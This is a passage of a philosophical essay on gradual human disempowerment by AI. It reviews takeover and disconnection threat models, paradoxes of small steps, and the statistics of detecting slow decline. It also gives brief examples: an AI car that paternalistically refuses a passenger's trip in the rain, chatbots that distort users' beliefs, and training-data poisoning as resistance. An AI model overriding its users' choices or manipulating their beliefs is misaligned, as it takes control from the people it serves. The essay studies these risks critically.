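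This is why Kulveit and colleagues emphasize the links between systems. An office can lose the ability to do its own work without endangering humanity, as long as someone outside it can order a change. The loss becomes permanent when everyone who could give that order depends on the same machines or has lost the power to enforce it.

The example also shows that the decision score is a flawed measure of influence. After approval by default, software settles most claims, so the score falls steeply, yet people could restore the old arrangement within a few years. Conversely, the score can stay high while influence disappears. A minister might personally sign every law but have no idea what the laws contain, because AI systems drafted them and explained them to her.

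Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. Either measure might keep the benefits office in the second row of the table. They regard such measures mostly as stopgaps, because the more money automation saves, the harder people will try to get around the rules. For example, an overseer with 50 claims a day could technically comply by approving them all.

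### A guardian with good intentions

The software might also make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers and pay people sooner. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) considers a similar possibility for humanity as a whole. He argues that people would suffer an existential loss even if artificial general intelligence, a system able to do a wide range of human tasks on its own, acted in humanity's best interests. As AI improved, people would hand over more decisions until they reached a tipping point, after which deciding for themselves would only make their lives worse. Institutions would then come to prefer the machine's decisions too.

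Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's money and life. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years in one, under her father's control, while she continued to tour and perform. An AI guardian could be much better informed than her father and still feel oppressive. Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its passenger to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. The car may have good reasons. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

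His argument depends heavily on the assumption that no benefit could compensate for the loss of autonomy. To defend it, he recalls that American slave owners claimed their slaves were happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were unhappy. But slavery also involved beatings and the sale of children, so people can condemn it without thinking that autonomy outweighs everything else. Spears's conservatorship is a better comparison, although she wanted to leave it and a court could release her. Someone who lets an AI choose her dinner and can stop tomorrow has not lost her autonomy in the same sense. She may also enjoy choosing for herself, in which case a worse dinner that she chose could be better for her.

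Krook is more persuasive about what happens when people can't simply stop. He expects them to lose abilities they no longer practise. This de-skilling is the difference between the second and third rows of the benefits table. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 knowledge workers, which collected 936 examples of AI use at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it cannot show that anyone's abilities had declined.

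If de-skilling happens on a large scale, lost influence is hard to separate from changed nature. People who leave all their decisions to machines may become worse at weighing reasons, and the capacities score would then fall after the decision score. Finneron-Burns's case of people who rely on technology until they lose their intelligence could be the last stage of this process. Krook's fear that humans will become more like machines concerns human nature as well as power.

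### When machines no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people becoming unnecessary. The philosopher David Roden had earlier used a similar kind of independence to define the posthuman. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he argues that something becomes posthuman by leaving a network he calls the Wide Human, not by losing a human essence. The network contains the members of *Homo sapiens* and their languages, cities, tools and institutions. Something belongs to the network if it depends on it to keep functioning and contributes to it in return. Mobile phones, farm animals and toothbrushes are therefore all "wide humans".

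Roden then defines descent broadly enough to include machines. A wide descendant is anything that a technical process produces from part of the network or from an earlier wide descendant. It becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to function and reproduce outside the network, and whatever descends from it is posthuman too. AI did not qualify when Roden was writing, because people had to build, maintain and power it, and people still build the data centres it runs on.

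Roden prefers this test to Agar's, which looks for barriers to breeding. Laboratories can already move genes between species, and the ability to interbreed doesn't help classify beings that do not reproduce sexually. Roden's test applies in the same way to an altered human, an uploaded mind and a robot.

Roden calls disconnection an event and an unprecedented discontinuity, which suggests a definite date, but he also accepts that it could happen gradually, take much longer than a human lifetime, or remain partial. Suppose an automated complex of mines and factories needs 100 kinds of goods and services from people, and each year it starts supplying one more itself. After 100 years it needs none from people, so the last change looks like a natural cutoff. But if the final item is a spare part that lasts 50 years, the complex could run for half a century without people even before it can make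 the part. Whether it is already independent at that point depends on how long independence has to last, which the definition does not specify.

Disconnection therefore looks like another vague process, though it involves more discoverable facts than the heap does. Engineers could find out whether the complex would keep running for a year, or ten years, if people stopped supplying it. The answers would not depend on how anyone used the word "posthuman". But it would still be vague how long the complex must be able to run without people to count as having left the network.

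Disconnection and disempowerment can also occur separately. If self-copying probes left the solar system and never came back, they would be posthuman on Roden's account, but people on Earth would have as much influence as before. Conversely, an AI-run economy might still need a million human technicians to repair its machines but give them no say in anything. Kulveit and colleagues similarly compare disempowered people to cattle in an industrial farm, which are essential to the farm but have no influence over how it runs.

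Roden also does not claim that disconnection must be bad. He defines it without judging whether it is good or bad, and he thinks people could not assess posthuman lives properly until posthumans existed. We could use his account to identify when something new had begun, but it would leave open whether those who remained had suffered a catastrophe.

### Slow damage and a sudden collapse

Neither Roden's account nor that of Kulveit and colleagues requires a dramatic final event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow process that does end in one. In this accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually reduce society's ability to cope with trouble, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts it with a decisive catastrophe, in which a single extremely capable system suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity,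 as in the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals can enter larger networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who have learned to distrust every source of information cannot agree on what to do. Riots break out, regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other.

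The scenario does not fit the theory perfectly. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. But the attack in the scenario hits three continents' power supplies at once, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better illustration might begin with a bank failure or a bad storm of a kind that earlier generations had handled without much difficulty.

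The gradual steps also play a different role in this account than in the sorites argument. Suppose that resilience starts at 100 and falls one point at a time, that shocks range evenly in size from 0 to 100, and that society survives any shock smaller than its resilience. At a resilience of 90, one shock in ten is fatal; at 40, six in ten are. No single loss of a point causes the collapse, but each one makes collapse more likely, and the collapse itself could have a definite date.

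Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. Interconnection explains why a collapse might be global, but does much less to explain why it would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic.

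Her account and that of Kulveit and colleagues can call for different remedies. Institutions become fragile and break in her account, whereas in theirs they might work very well, with high growth and little crime, while people mattered less and less. A power grid that ran and repaired itself without human staff might survive a shock that would otherwise cause a collapse, but it would also further reduce the need for people.

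### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He is a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, and his paper draws mainly on sociology and the history of technology. He argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how people notice a change, decide what it means and organize against it.

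Interpretation matters because people act on what they believe. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Beliefs about AI could have similarly large effects, and a widely believed prediction of human disempowerment might provoke the resistance that prevents it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the reaction to the expected arrival of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to change how people develop or govern it, possibly before the technology arrives.

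Organized resistance has many precedents. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and screenwriters' demands for rules on the use of AI. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people it has put out of work. Many of those people would be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier displaced workers.

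He expects divisions in private life too. In one study he cites, children formed a strong bond within days with robots that could not speak. Other people react against anyone who restricts their freedom, and might do the same with a machine that guides them for their own good. Krook expects people to give up their liberty for convenience, but some would probably reject the guidance and insist on driving to the party in the rain.

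The charge that the accounts contain only harmful feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes partial recoveries, and she mentions that stabilizing feedback may at some point fail to contain an escalating process. Her scenario is also full of conflict, but resistance tends to make things worse, as when citizens object to surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution too, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. They think it is still possible to intervene, however. A fairer version of Jedlička's complaint is that neither account examines how resistance might succeed.

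His criticism affects Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that the losses will continue until they are worldwide and permanent. It doesn't affect much of the rest of their argument. Institutions may still serve people partly because the institutions need them, and AI may still reduce that need. The criticism has little bearing on Roden, who defines disconnection without claiming that it will happen.

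The historical examples also support Jedlička's argument less than it needs. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Workers would therefore have to resist while their labor was still needed. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly erupted. By then a strike might have no effect, and he admits that a failed uprising could strengthen those already in power.

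His argument is stronger when he doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies develop and use it. These differences could lead to different futures, and if even one large region kept people in charge, the loss would not be worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries which give up the economic benefits of AI could become weaker than those whose populations have lost the most influence. The seriousness of this risk depends on how much growth they give up. If two equal economies grew at 2% and 3% a year, the faster one would be about 1.6 times as large after 50 years, a gap that exists between many neighbouring countries today. If they grew at 2% and 10%, it would be about 44 times as large, and the slower country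 might not keep its independence for long.

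## Whether acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

A country that hands more decisions to machines because its rivals are doing so may be making its best available choice every time. If every country reasons this way, they may all end up in a situation none of them would have chosen. In many objections to gradual change, people likewise see little wrong with any single step but think the result would be terrible. They could be wrong about the result or about one of the steps, or acceptable steps might really add up to something unacceptable.

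### Grains, doses and bricks

Small steps can lead to a bad result in different ways, which are easy to confuse. Taking one grain from a heap seems to make no difference to whether it is a heap, but this puzzle is about how the word "heap" applies, and nobody need be worse off at any point. Each small dose of a poison that builds up in the body does a little harm, so it isn't puzzling that a thousand doses can kill someone. Pulling one brick out of a building may do nothing or may bring the whole building down.

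The transformation series could contain all of these kinds of step. Losing a point of the body score might leave everyone as well off as before and only raise the question of whether "human" still applies. Losing a point of the capacities score might do a small harm by making people slightly worse at following a long argument. Losing a point of the decision score might remove the last engineer who could restart a power grid by hand. The next fault would then black out a continent, and a better definition of "human" would not prevent that.

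### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a person who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week she may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one, but she can never turn it down. Each increase earns her $10,000. She cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, yet the high settings are agonizing. If she takes every offer, she ends up with $10 million and a life of agony, and would gladly return the money to be free of the pain.

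In Quinn's description, which White (2017) quotes at length, she can try out different settings at the start of each week before the dial goes back to where it was. She therefore knows how bad the highest settings are, but she still seems to have a good reason to turn the dial up one more notch. Her preferences are circular. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, but she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. This violates standard theories of rational choice, although most people would probably share each of these preferences.

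One argument suggests that she must be wrong about at least one turn. If all 1,000 turns together leave her worse off, their values add up to a negative number, so at least one of them must be negative. The argument assumes that each turn has its own value and that these values can be added. It also implies that at least one turn she cannot feel harms her more than $10,000 benefits her. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter in the book *Paradox Lost*, accepts this implication and holds that an undetectable increase in pain can outweigh a detectable benefit.

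*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, describes Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's proposal for revealing the hidden increase in pain. The self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, which is some evidence that the next one hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They add that the puzzle survives even if she can feel every increase, since $10,000 is a lot of money for barely noticeable extra pain.

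### Permission to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman think she can be right about every turn and still be irrational if she takes them all. They compare her to someone writing a book. The writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, though she would have enjoyed another article and could have read it without endangering the book. The same is true of every other article, but if she always kept reading, she would never finish. They call writing the book a vague project, because no particular moment of work is necessary to complete it.

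On their account, a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and it permits her to work on it at moments when she would rather do something else. The self-torturer has two such projects, living relatively free of pain and making enough money. The first permits her to stop turning the dial, and the second requires her not to stop too early. She is rational if she ends up with an acceptable amount of both. It would be irrational for her never to stop, even though no single turn was the mistake.

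This explains why one person can reasonably accept an offer that another can reasonably refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as one of the settings on the dial. A trustworthy experimenter offers him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't feel. It would be odd for him to refuse. The self-torturer can reasonably refuse a similar offer because she knows that another will follow. If she forgot each turn and expected no more offers, she could reasonably accept every one and end up in agony. Successive generations might likewise reach an unacceptable result through reasonable choices if each thought it faced only one small change.

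*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that an interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. The self-torturer wants less pain rather than more, not some vague level called "relatively free of pain", so each increase in pain counts against turning the dial. If that is right, she needs no special permission to stop, because at some point another turn will not be worth it.

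### A peak that is hard to find

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the standard theory along these lines. In his example, each turn earns the self-torturer money worth 5 units, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how early turns can be worthwhile and later ones harmful.

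| Setting | Value of the money | Badness of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

She should stop at setting 10. The next turn would bring her 5 units of money and 5.8 units of pain, so it would be a bad deal even if nobody made her another offer. In real life her preferences are less exact, so there is a range of settings where it is unclear whether she has reached the best stopping point. Elson therefore treats the puzzle as a practical version of the heap paradox. The claim that one more turn is always worth it is a tolerance premise, and it is false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. He thinks she should simply pick a setting within the unclear range.

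Elson also distinguishes wanting something to be the case from wanting more of something. He borrows the example of a shepherd who needs a cairn, a pile of stones to mark a path, by nightfall. Half a cairn is useless to him, so once it is too late to finish, he has no reason to carry another stone. The self-torturer, however far she has gone, still has a reason to stop, because more pain is always worse. In the human series, someone who cares only whether humanity exists has no reason to resist further change once it is clearly gone, but someone who wants people to keep as much of their present capacities as possible still has a reason to resist at stage 90.

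Elson admits he has not solved the whole puzzle. He sets aside increases in pain that nobody can feel, which he says cause trouble for every view. His curve also doesn't help with another of Tenenbaum and Raffman's examples, a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer. If that risk were 1%, 100 cigarettes would carry a 63% risk, but the trade-off would be no worse for the hundredth than for the first. On the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should therefore smoke always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can surely be reasonable to smoke a few and quit. A defender of the standard theory can answer that anyone who finds the 63% risk unacceptable shouldn't have thought one cigarette worth a 1% risk. That answer is consistent, but it also implies that many ordinary people who sometimes drive slightly too fast are unreasonable.

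### A slight difference with an enormous effect

Someone might reply that one step ends humanity and does nearly all the harm. Suppose it is the 48th, when each score falls from 53 to 52. Pummer calls it "hypersensitivity" when a slight difference of one sort makes, by itself, a radical difference of another sort. In one of his examples, a person deserves hell instead of heaven because she uttered one more mild obscenity. Most people would find that very hard to believe, and it is about as hard to believe that a one-point drop in each score could by itself turn a good world into a catastrophe.

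A small change can cause a disaster by setting off many other changes that together do the damage. If a builder pulls a brick from the middle of a building, the bricks around it may wobble until the whole building falls down. It would be much stranger if removing the topmost brick, and leaving every other brick in place, made a large difference to whether there was still a building. So a person who says that the 48th step is catastrophic should be able to say what it sets off, such as a failure that nobody can repair.

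The problem remains even if it is vague which step causes the loss. Pummer imagines 100 worlds that are exactly alike in every natural respect, yet 99 are very good and one is not good at all. This is absurd, and it is still absurd if it is indeterminate which world is the exception. Likewise, if it is incredible that one of 60 steps causes the whole loss, it is still incredible if it is indeterminate which step does.

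If no single step triggers the loss, it must be spread across the series. Suppose there are 100 steps, and each takes 1 unit of value from people but gives them 2 units in health or convenience. Then every step is worth taking, and by stage 100 people have gained 200 units and lost 100. Someone who still thinks the end is a disaster must say that the total loss is larger than 100 units, that later steps do more harm than earlier ones, or that no amount of convenience can make up for the loss.

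Pummer uses an argument from population ethics to show that the last of these answers can bring hypersensitivity back. It starts with ten billion people who have excellent lives, and at each step the population grows enormously while the quality of life falls slightly. If each step is an improvement, a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than the original ten billion. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. One could avoid it by saying that, at some level of quality of life, no number of extra people can compensate for a slight fall. But if we lower people's quality of life one person at a time, at some point one person's slight loss must cancel the value of adding any number of good lives.

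Pummer's argument assumes that adding people with good lives makes the world better, which many philosophers deny. He thinks the most puzzling arguments of this kind have no comfortable solution, and that we can only look for the least implausible one. Parfit pointed out that these arguments differ from the heap puzzle, because each step is supposed to make things better, whereas each grain is supposed to make no difference. An exact definition of "heap" might settle the heap puzzle, but no definition can settle whether a larger population is worth a slightly lower quality of life.

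### A thousand delegators

So far a single judge has weighed all the harms and benefits. Now suppose 1,000 companies each decide whether to delegate their decisions to machines. A company that delegates gains 2 units, but it also weakens the institutions they all rely on, so each of the 1,000 companies, itself included, loses 0.01 units. Whatever the others do, the company ends up 1.99 units better off than if it hadn't delegated. But its decision causes total losses of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units for a gain of 2.

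| Companies that delegate | Result for each that delegates | Result for each that does not | Total for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.99 | −0.01 | −8 |
| 200 | 0 | −2 | −1,600 |
| 500 | −3 | −5 | −4,000 |
| 1,000 | −8 | – | −8,000 |

When all 1,000 companies delegate, each gains 2 and loses 10, so each ends at −8. A company that refused while the other 999 delegated would do even worse, ending at −9.99. Gradual disempowerment could work the same way if each firm or government gained by relying on machines while everyone shared the loss of human influence.

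Nothing in this example is vague. The numbers are exact, everyone can know them, and the first step already does the group more harm than good. A company still gains by taking it because it bears only a thousandth of the harm. A single owner of all 1,000 companies would weigh a gain of 2 against a loss of 10 and refuse the first step. The self-torturer can solve her problem by deciding to stop, since she feels all of her own pain, but the companies need to change what each of them stands to gain. Charging each company 3 units for delegating would turn its advantage of 1.99 into a loss of 1.01, so none of them would delegate.

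### When a slope is slippery

People who accept a small step often worry about what others will do next. Bernard Williams distinguished two kinds of slippery slope argument. The horrible result argument is an objection to what lies at the bottom of the slope. The arbitrary result argument is an objection to there being a slope at all, since any place to stop on it would be arbitrary. The paradox of the heap supports the second objection, but the arbitrariness of a stopping place doesn't by itself make anyone go past it. A horrible result argument therefore needs some other reason to expect people to keep going.

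In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) looks for such reasons in law and politics. He calls a case a slippery slope if a decision that a person might like makes others materially more likely to take a further decision that she opposes. A slippery slope argument against the first decision is sound if the added risk outweighs the benefit. For example, if a step brings 1 unit of benefit and the feared result would do 100 units of harm, she should oppose the step when it raises the probability of that result by more than one percentage point.

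Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration could make people think of gun ownership as a privilege, or give supporters of gun control political momentum. It could also discourage some people from buying guns, which would leave fewer voters to oppose a ban. Volokh finds two other routes more plausible. With a register, the government knows which houses to search, which makes confiscation cheaper, and the police might also have legal grounds for the searches.

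Similar mechanisms could operate in the transformation series. Revenue from brain implants for patients pays for the surgeons, factories and safety trials that would make implants for healthy people cheaper. As companies delegate more work, fewer voters have jobs to defend. A clear distinction between treatment and enhancement would not necessarily stop either process. Volokh argues that the question is whether other people are likely to draw the line in a given place, not whether someone could.

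*Living on a Slippery Slope* warns that slippery slope arguments can sound persuasive when the details are vague or missing. It adds that even when such an argument is sound, another argument can always make the same point, usually better. A critic of implants could, for example, argue directly that clinics will sell them to healthy people once the price falls. Volokh also points out that fear of a slope can block a useful measure that most people would support. A firm limit on later steps can make the first step safer. Someone who dreads compulsory implants might vote to fund them for Parkinson's patients if a constitutional right protected everyone from being forced to have one.

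### The reversal test

Resistance to small steps may also be a bias towards whatever people have now. Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this bias in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, such as human intelligence, she should explain why the present level is better than those just above and below it. If she can't, she has some reason to suspect that she prefers it only because it is the present level.

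They also describe a more elaborate version. A chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, so doctors use a permanent gene therapy to raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become cleverer than they were originally unless somebody intervenes. Few would want to damage their brains to return to the original level, which makes it hard to see why that level was the right one.

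Sometimes there is a good reason of the kind the test requires. A trait may have evolved to a level where both more and less of it would be harmful, or the change itself may be risky or expensive. The self-torturer at setting 10 in Elson's example could explain why both neighbouring settings are worse. Someone who opposes further delegation may not need such an explanation, because she might think people have already delegated too much, in which case she would welcome a step back. In the example of the companies, any move back towards zero helps the group.

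The test is most useful against people who regard present bodies and abilities as ideal without saying why. It works equally well against people at stage 60 who find both stage 50 and stage 70 repellent. But it does not address the objection of someone who agrees that the next step would be an improvement and opposes it because of what others will do afterwards.

### Choosing where to stop in advance

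Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before she starts and stick to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that if she plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26, she has little reason to expect that she will keep to any later plan, so she can foresee going all the way and regretting it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that if setting 26 is also acceptable and she stops there, she has more money and has done nothing irrational. They are probably right about one person who controls all of her own choices. Bratman's worry is more serious when the choices pass to new people, because those who inherit a plan to stop at stage 25 may not know why anyone made it.

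How precisely people need to choose a stopping point depends on the kind of harm. With Elson's numbers, stopping one setting too early or too late loses less than 1 unit out of 32.5, so a rough choice is good enough, though stopping six settings too late wipes out the entire gain. Small errors can matter more when a single step triggers the harm. If people know only that one of the steps from the 21st to the 80th will set off a collapse, and each is equally likely, going as far as stage 26 already carries a 10% risk. They would do better to stop early or find out which step triggers the collapse.

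Shared losses give the strongest reason to decide before the series begins. All 1,000 companies start at zero and would end at −8 if everyone delegated, so each has a reason to accept an enforceable ban. Once 100 have delegated, each of them is 1 unit ahead and each of the other 900 is 1 unit behind. Freezing delegation at that point would suit the 100 and lock in the others' losses, while returning everyone to zero would take away the 100 companies' gains.

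## Whether a slow catastrophe would be noticed in time

A decision to stop at a certain stage is useless unless people can tell when they have reached it. If human influence is declining, someone has to notice while there is still time to act. People might miss the decline because they have forgotten how much influence they used to have, or because each year's loss is too small to tell apart from measurement error.

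### Forgetting what was normal

In 1995 the marine biologist Daniel Pauly described how fisheries scientists lose track of long declines. Each generation takes the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as its baseline, the natural level from which it measures later losses. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Pauly called this "shifting baselines". In a later article in The Solutions Journal, he extended the idea to how every generation judges "the world and society around it".

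People can mistake a depleted ecosystem for a normal one. At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who used beach nets thought people had overfished one shark species, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* describes snapper nurseries in New Zealand that people regard as healthy even though the young snapper are missing.

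*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages perceived their environment. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of those 64 (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. The gap was sometimes very large, as in Italy, where the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

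The review has important weaknesses. It counted how many results went each way, without weighing effect sizes or study quality. Researchers who found no difference between age groups may not have published their results. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, although Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, since nearly all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse. None of the studies followed the same people over time, so the review cannot show that a population's baseline fell.

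All of this evidence is about nature, and about 80% of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers. The claim that people would forget lost influence in the same way is an inference. Records of who held influence are also better than records of past fish populations. A historian in 2070 could use old payrolls and case files to work out who decided disability claims in 2020. But someone has to want to know, and Soga and Gaston warn that telling people about past conditions often has only a small and short-lived effect.

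People get used to improvements too. Someone who grew up with clean tap water rarely thinks about cholera. So if people have stopped noticing a change, that doesn't show the change was bad.

Shifting baselines also don't stop a generation from knowing that things are getting worse, though it can still badly underestimate how much has been lost. Suppose the transformation series moves one stage a year. A woman who forms her idea of normal life at stage 30 and is still alive at stage 80 has seen every score fall by 50 points, and she would surely notice. But she doesn't count the 30 points lost before her time, and her granddaughter, whose idea of normal life forms at stage 80, doesn't count any of the 80.

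### A fall of one point a year

Within a single lifetime, the main obstacle to noticing a slow catastrophe is measurement error. Suppose researchers measure human influence once a year on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true value falls by 1 point a year. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of the readings are within 5 points of the true value.

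If two readings have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. With a change of 1 point per year, comparing this year with last year means looking for a 1-point change in noise of about 7 points, while comparing this year with a fixed baseline from 20 years ago means looking for a 20-point change in the same noise.

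Suppose a statistician raises an alarm whenever the second reading is at least 11.6 points below the first. If nothing were changing, noise would trigger the alarm in 5% of comparisons.

| Years between readings | Real fall | Chance of an alarm | Chance that the readings show no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 7% | 44% |
| 5 | 5 points | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 10 points | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 20 points | 88% | 0.2% |

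Comparing human influence with last year's level is almost useless for detecting a decline. The comparison triggers an alarm 7% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no decline, and in 44% of years human influence would appear to hold steady or grow. The yearly figures together do contain the information, because 20 yearly differences add up to exactly the 20-year difference, but a newspaper that reports only the latest change leaves out the earlier ones needed to calculate it.

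The statistician can do better by using every reading instead of just two. Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the readings have fallen below the baseline. Each year she subtracts a fixed allowance for ordinary noise from the shortfall and adds the result to the total. If the total would go below zero, she resets it to zero. She raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold.

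The usual allowance is half the size of the drop she wants to catch. To catch a sudden, lasting drop of 10 points, she sets the allowance at 5. After such a drop, the total grows by about 5 points a year and reaches the alarm threshold of 11.5 in a little over two years. To catch a drop of 5 points, she has to lower the allowance to 2.5, and the total then grows half as fast. The smaller allowance also lets more noise build up, so she has to double the threshold to 23 to keep the same strength of evidence. The alarm now takes about nine years, four times as long.

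In general, the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the drop. Halving the drop again, to 2.5 points, increases the delay to about 37 years, and a single lasting drop of 1 point would take around 230 years to detect.

A steady decline is easier to detect than a single small drop, because the shortfall keeps growing. If influence falls by 1 point a year and the statistician uses the version designed for a 5-point drop, the total passes 23 in about the ninth year. A single comparison with the baseline would take about 12 years to have an even chance of detecting the decline.

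This works only if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose a government office uses a shifting baseline, updating it every year to the average of the previous five years, which might look like good practice. If the true score falls by 1 point a year, it is always 3 points below that average. After the allowance of 2.5, the running total grows by half a point a year and takes about 46 years to reach the alarm threshold of 23. By then, people have lost nearly half of their influence.

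### What people ask a chatbot to decide

Nobody has a yearly index of human influence, but researchers have started to measure how individuals hand their judgment to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

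They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure her into putting economic growth ahead of nature when she otherwise would not. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planning authority, then send the comment even though it misrepresents her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

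Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because researchers can rarely see a user's real values in a chat. They had Claude models rate each conversation as showing none, mild, moderate or severe potential. The most common severe type was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a plot against him. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

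Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in personal matters:

- about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle;
- about 5% on society and culture, and about the same on health and wellness;
- under 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

In some of these conversations, users sent love letters and break-up messages almost exactly as Claude had written them. A few regretted it later ("it wasn't me"). The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations that a user had acted against their own values in this way, and signs in 0.048% that a user had adopted a distorted belief. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always go back to tell the chatbot.

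Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of the increase. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. The sample includes only people who chose to give a rating, and that group may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

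We can conclude little about society as a whole from these results, because the researchers looked at single conversations with one company's chatbot and could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. They point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured. For example, a voter who writes every letter herself might have no influence on an automated government, while one who copies a chatbot's letters might help bring that government down.

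The study also has no baseline from before chatbots. People have long taken bad advice from friends, priests and horoscopes, and nobody knows what share of those conversations would have been rated severe. The ratings start about two years after ChatGPT came out, so even the earliest ones cover people who had already had time to change their habits.

### How much work people have handed over

Some of the most detailed figures on delegation come from AI companies, which increasingly use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

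This is a poor measure of who decides. An engineer who chooses what to build, has Claude write it and checks the result has delegated the typing and much of the thinking, but perhaps not the decision. The figure also has little room left to rise. An increase from 80% to 95% looks modest, even though it means the share that people write has fallen by three-quarters.

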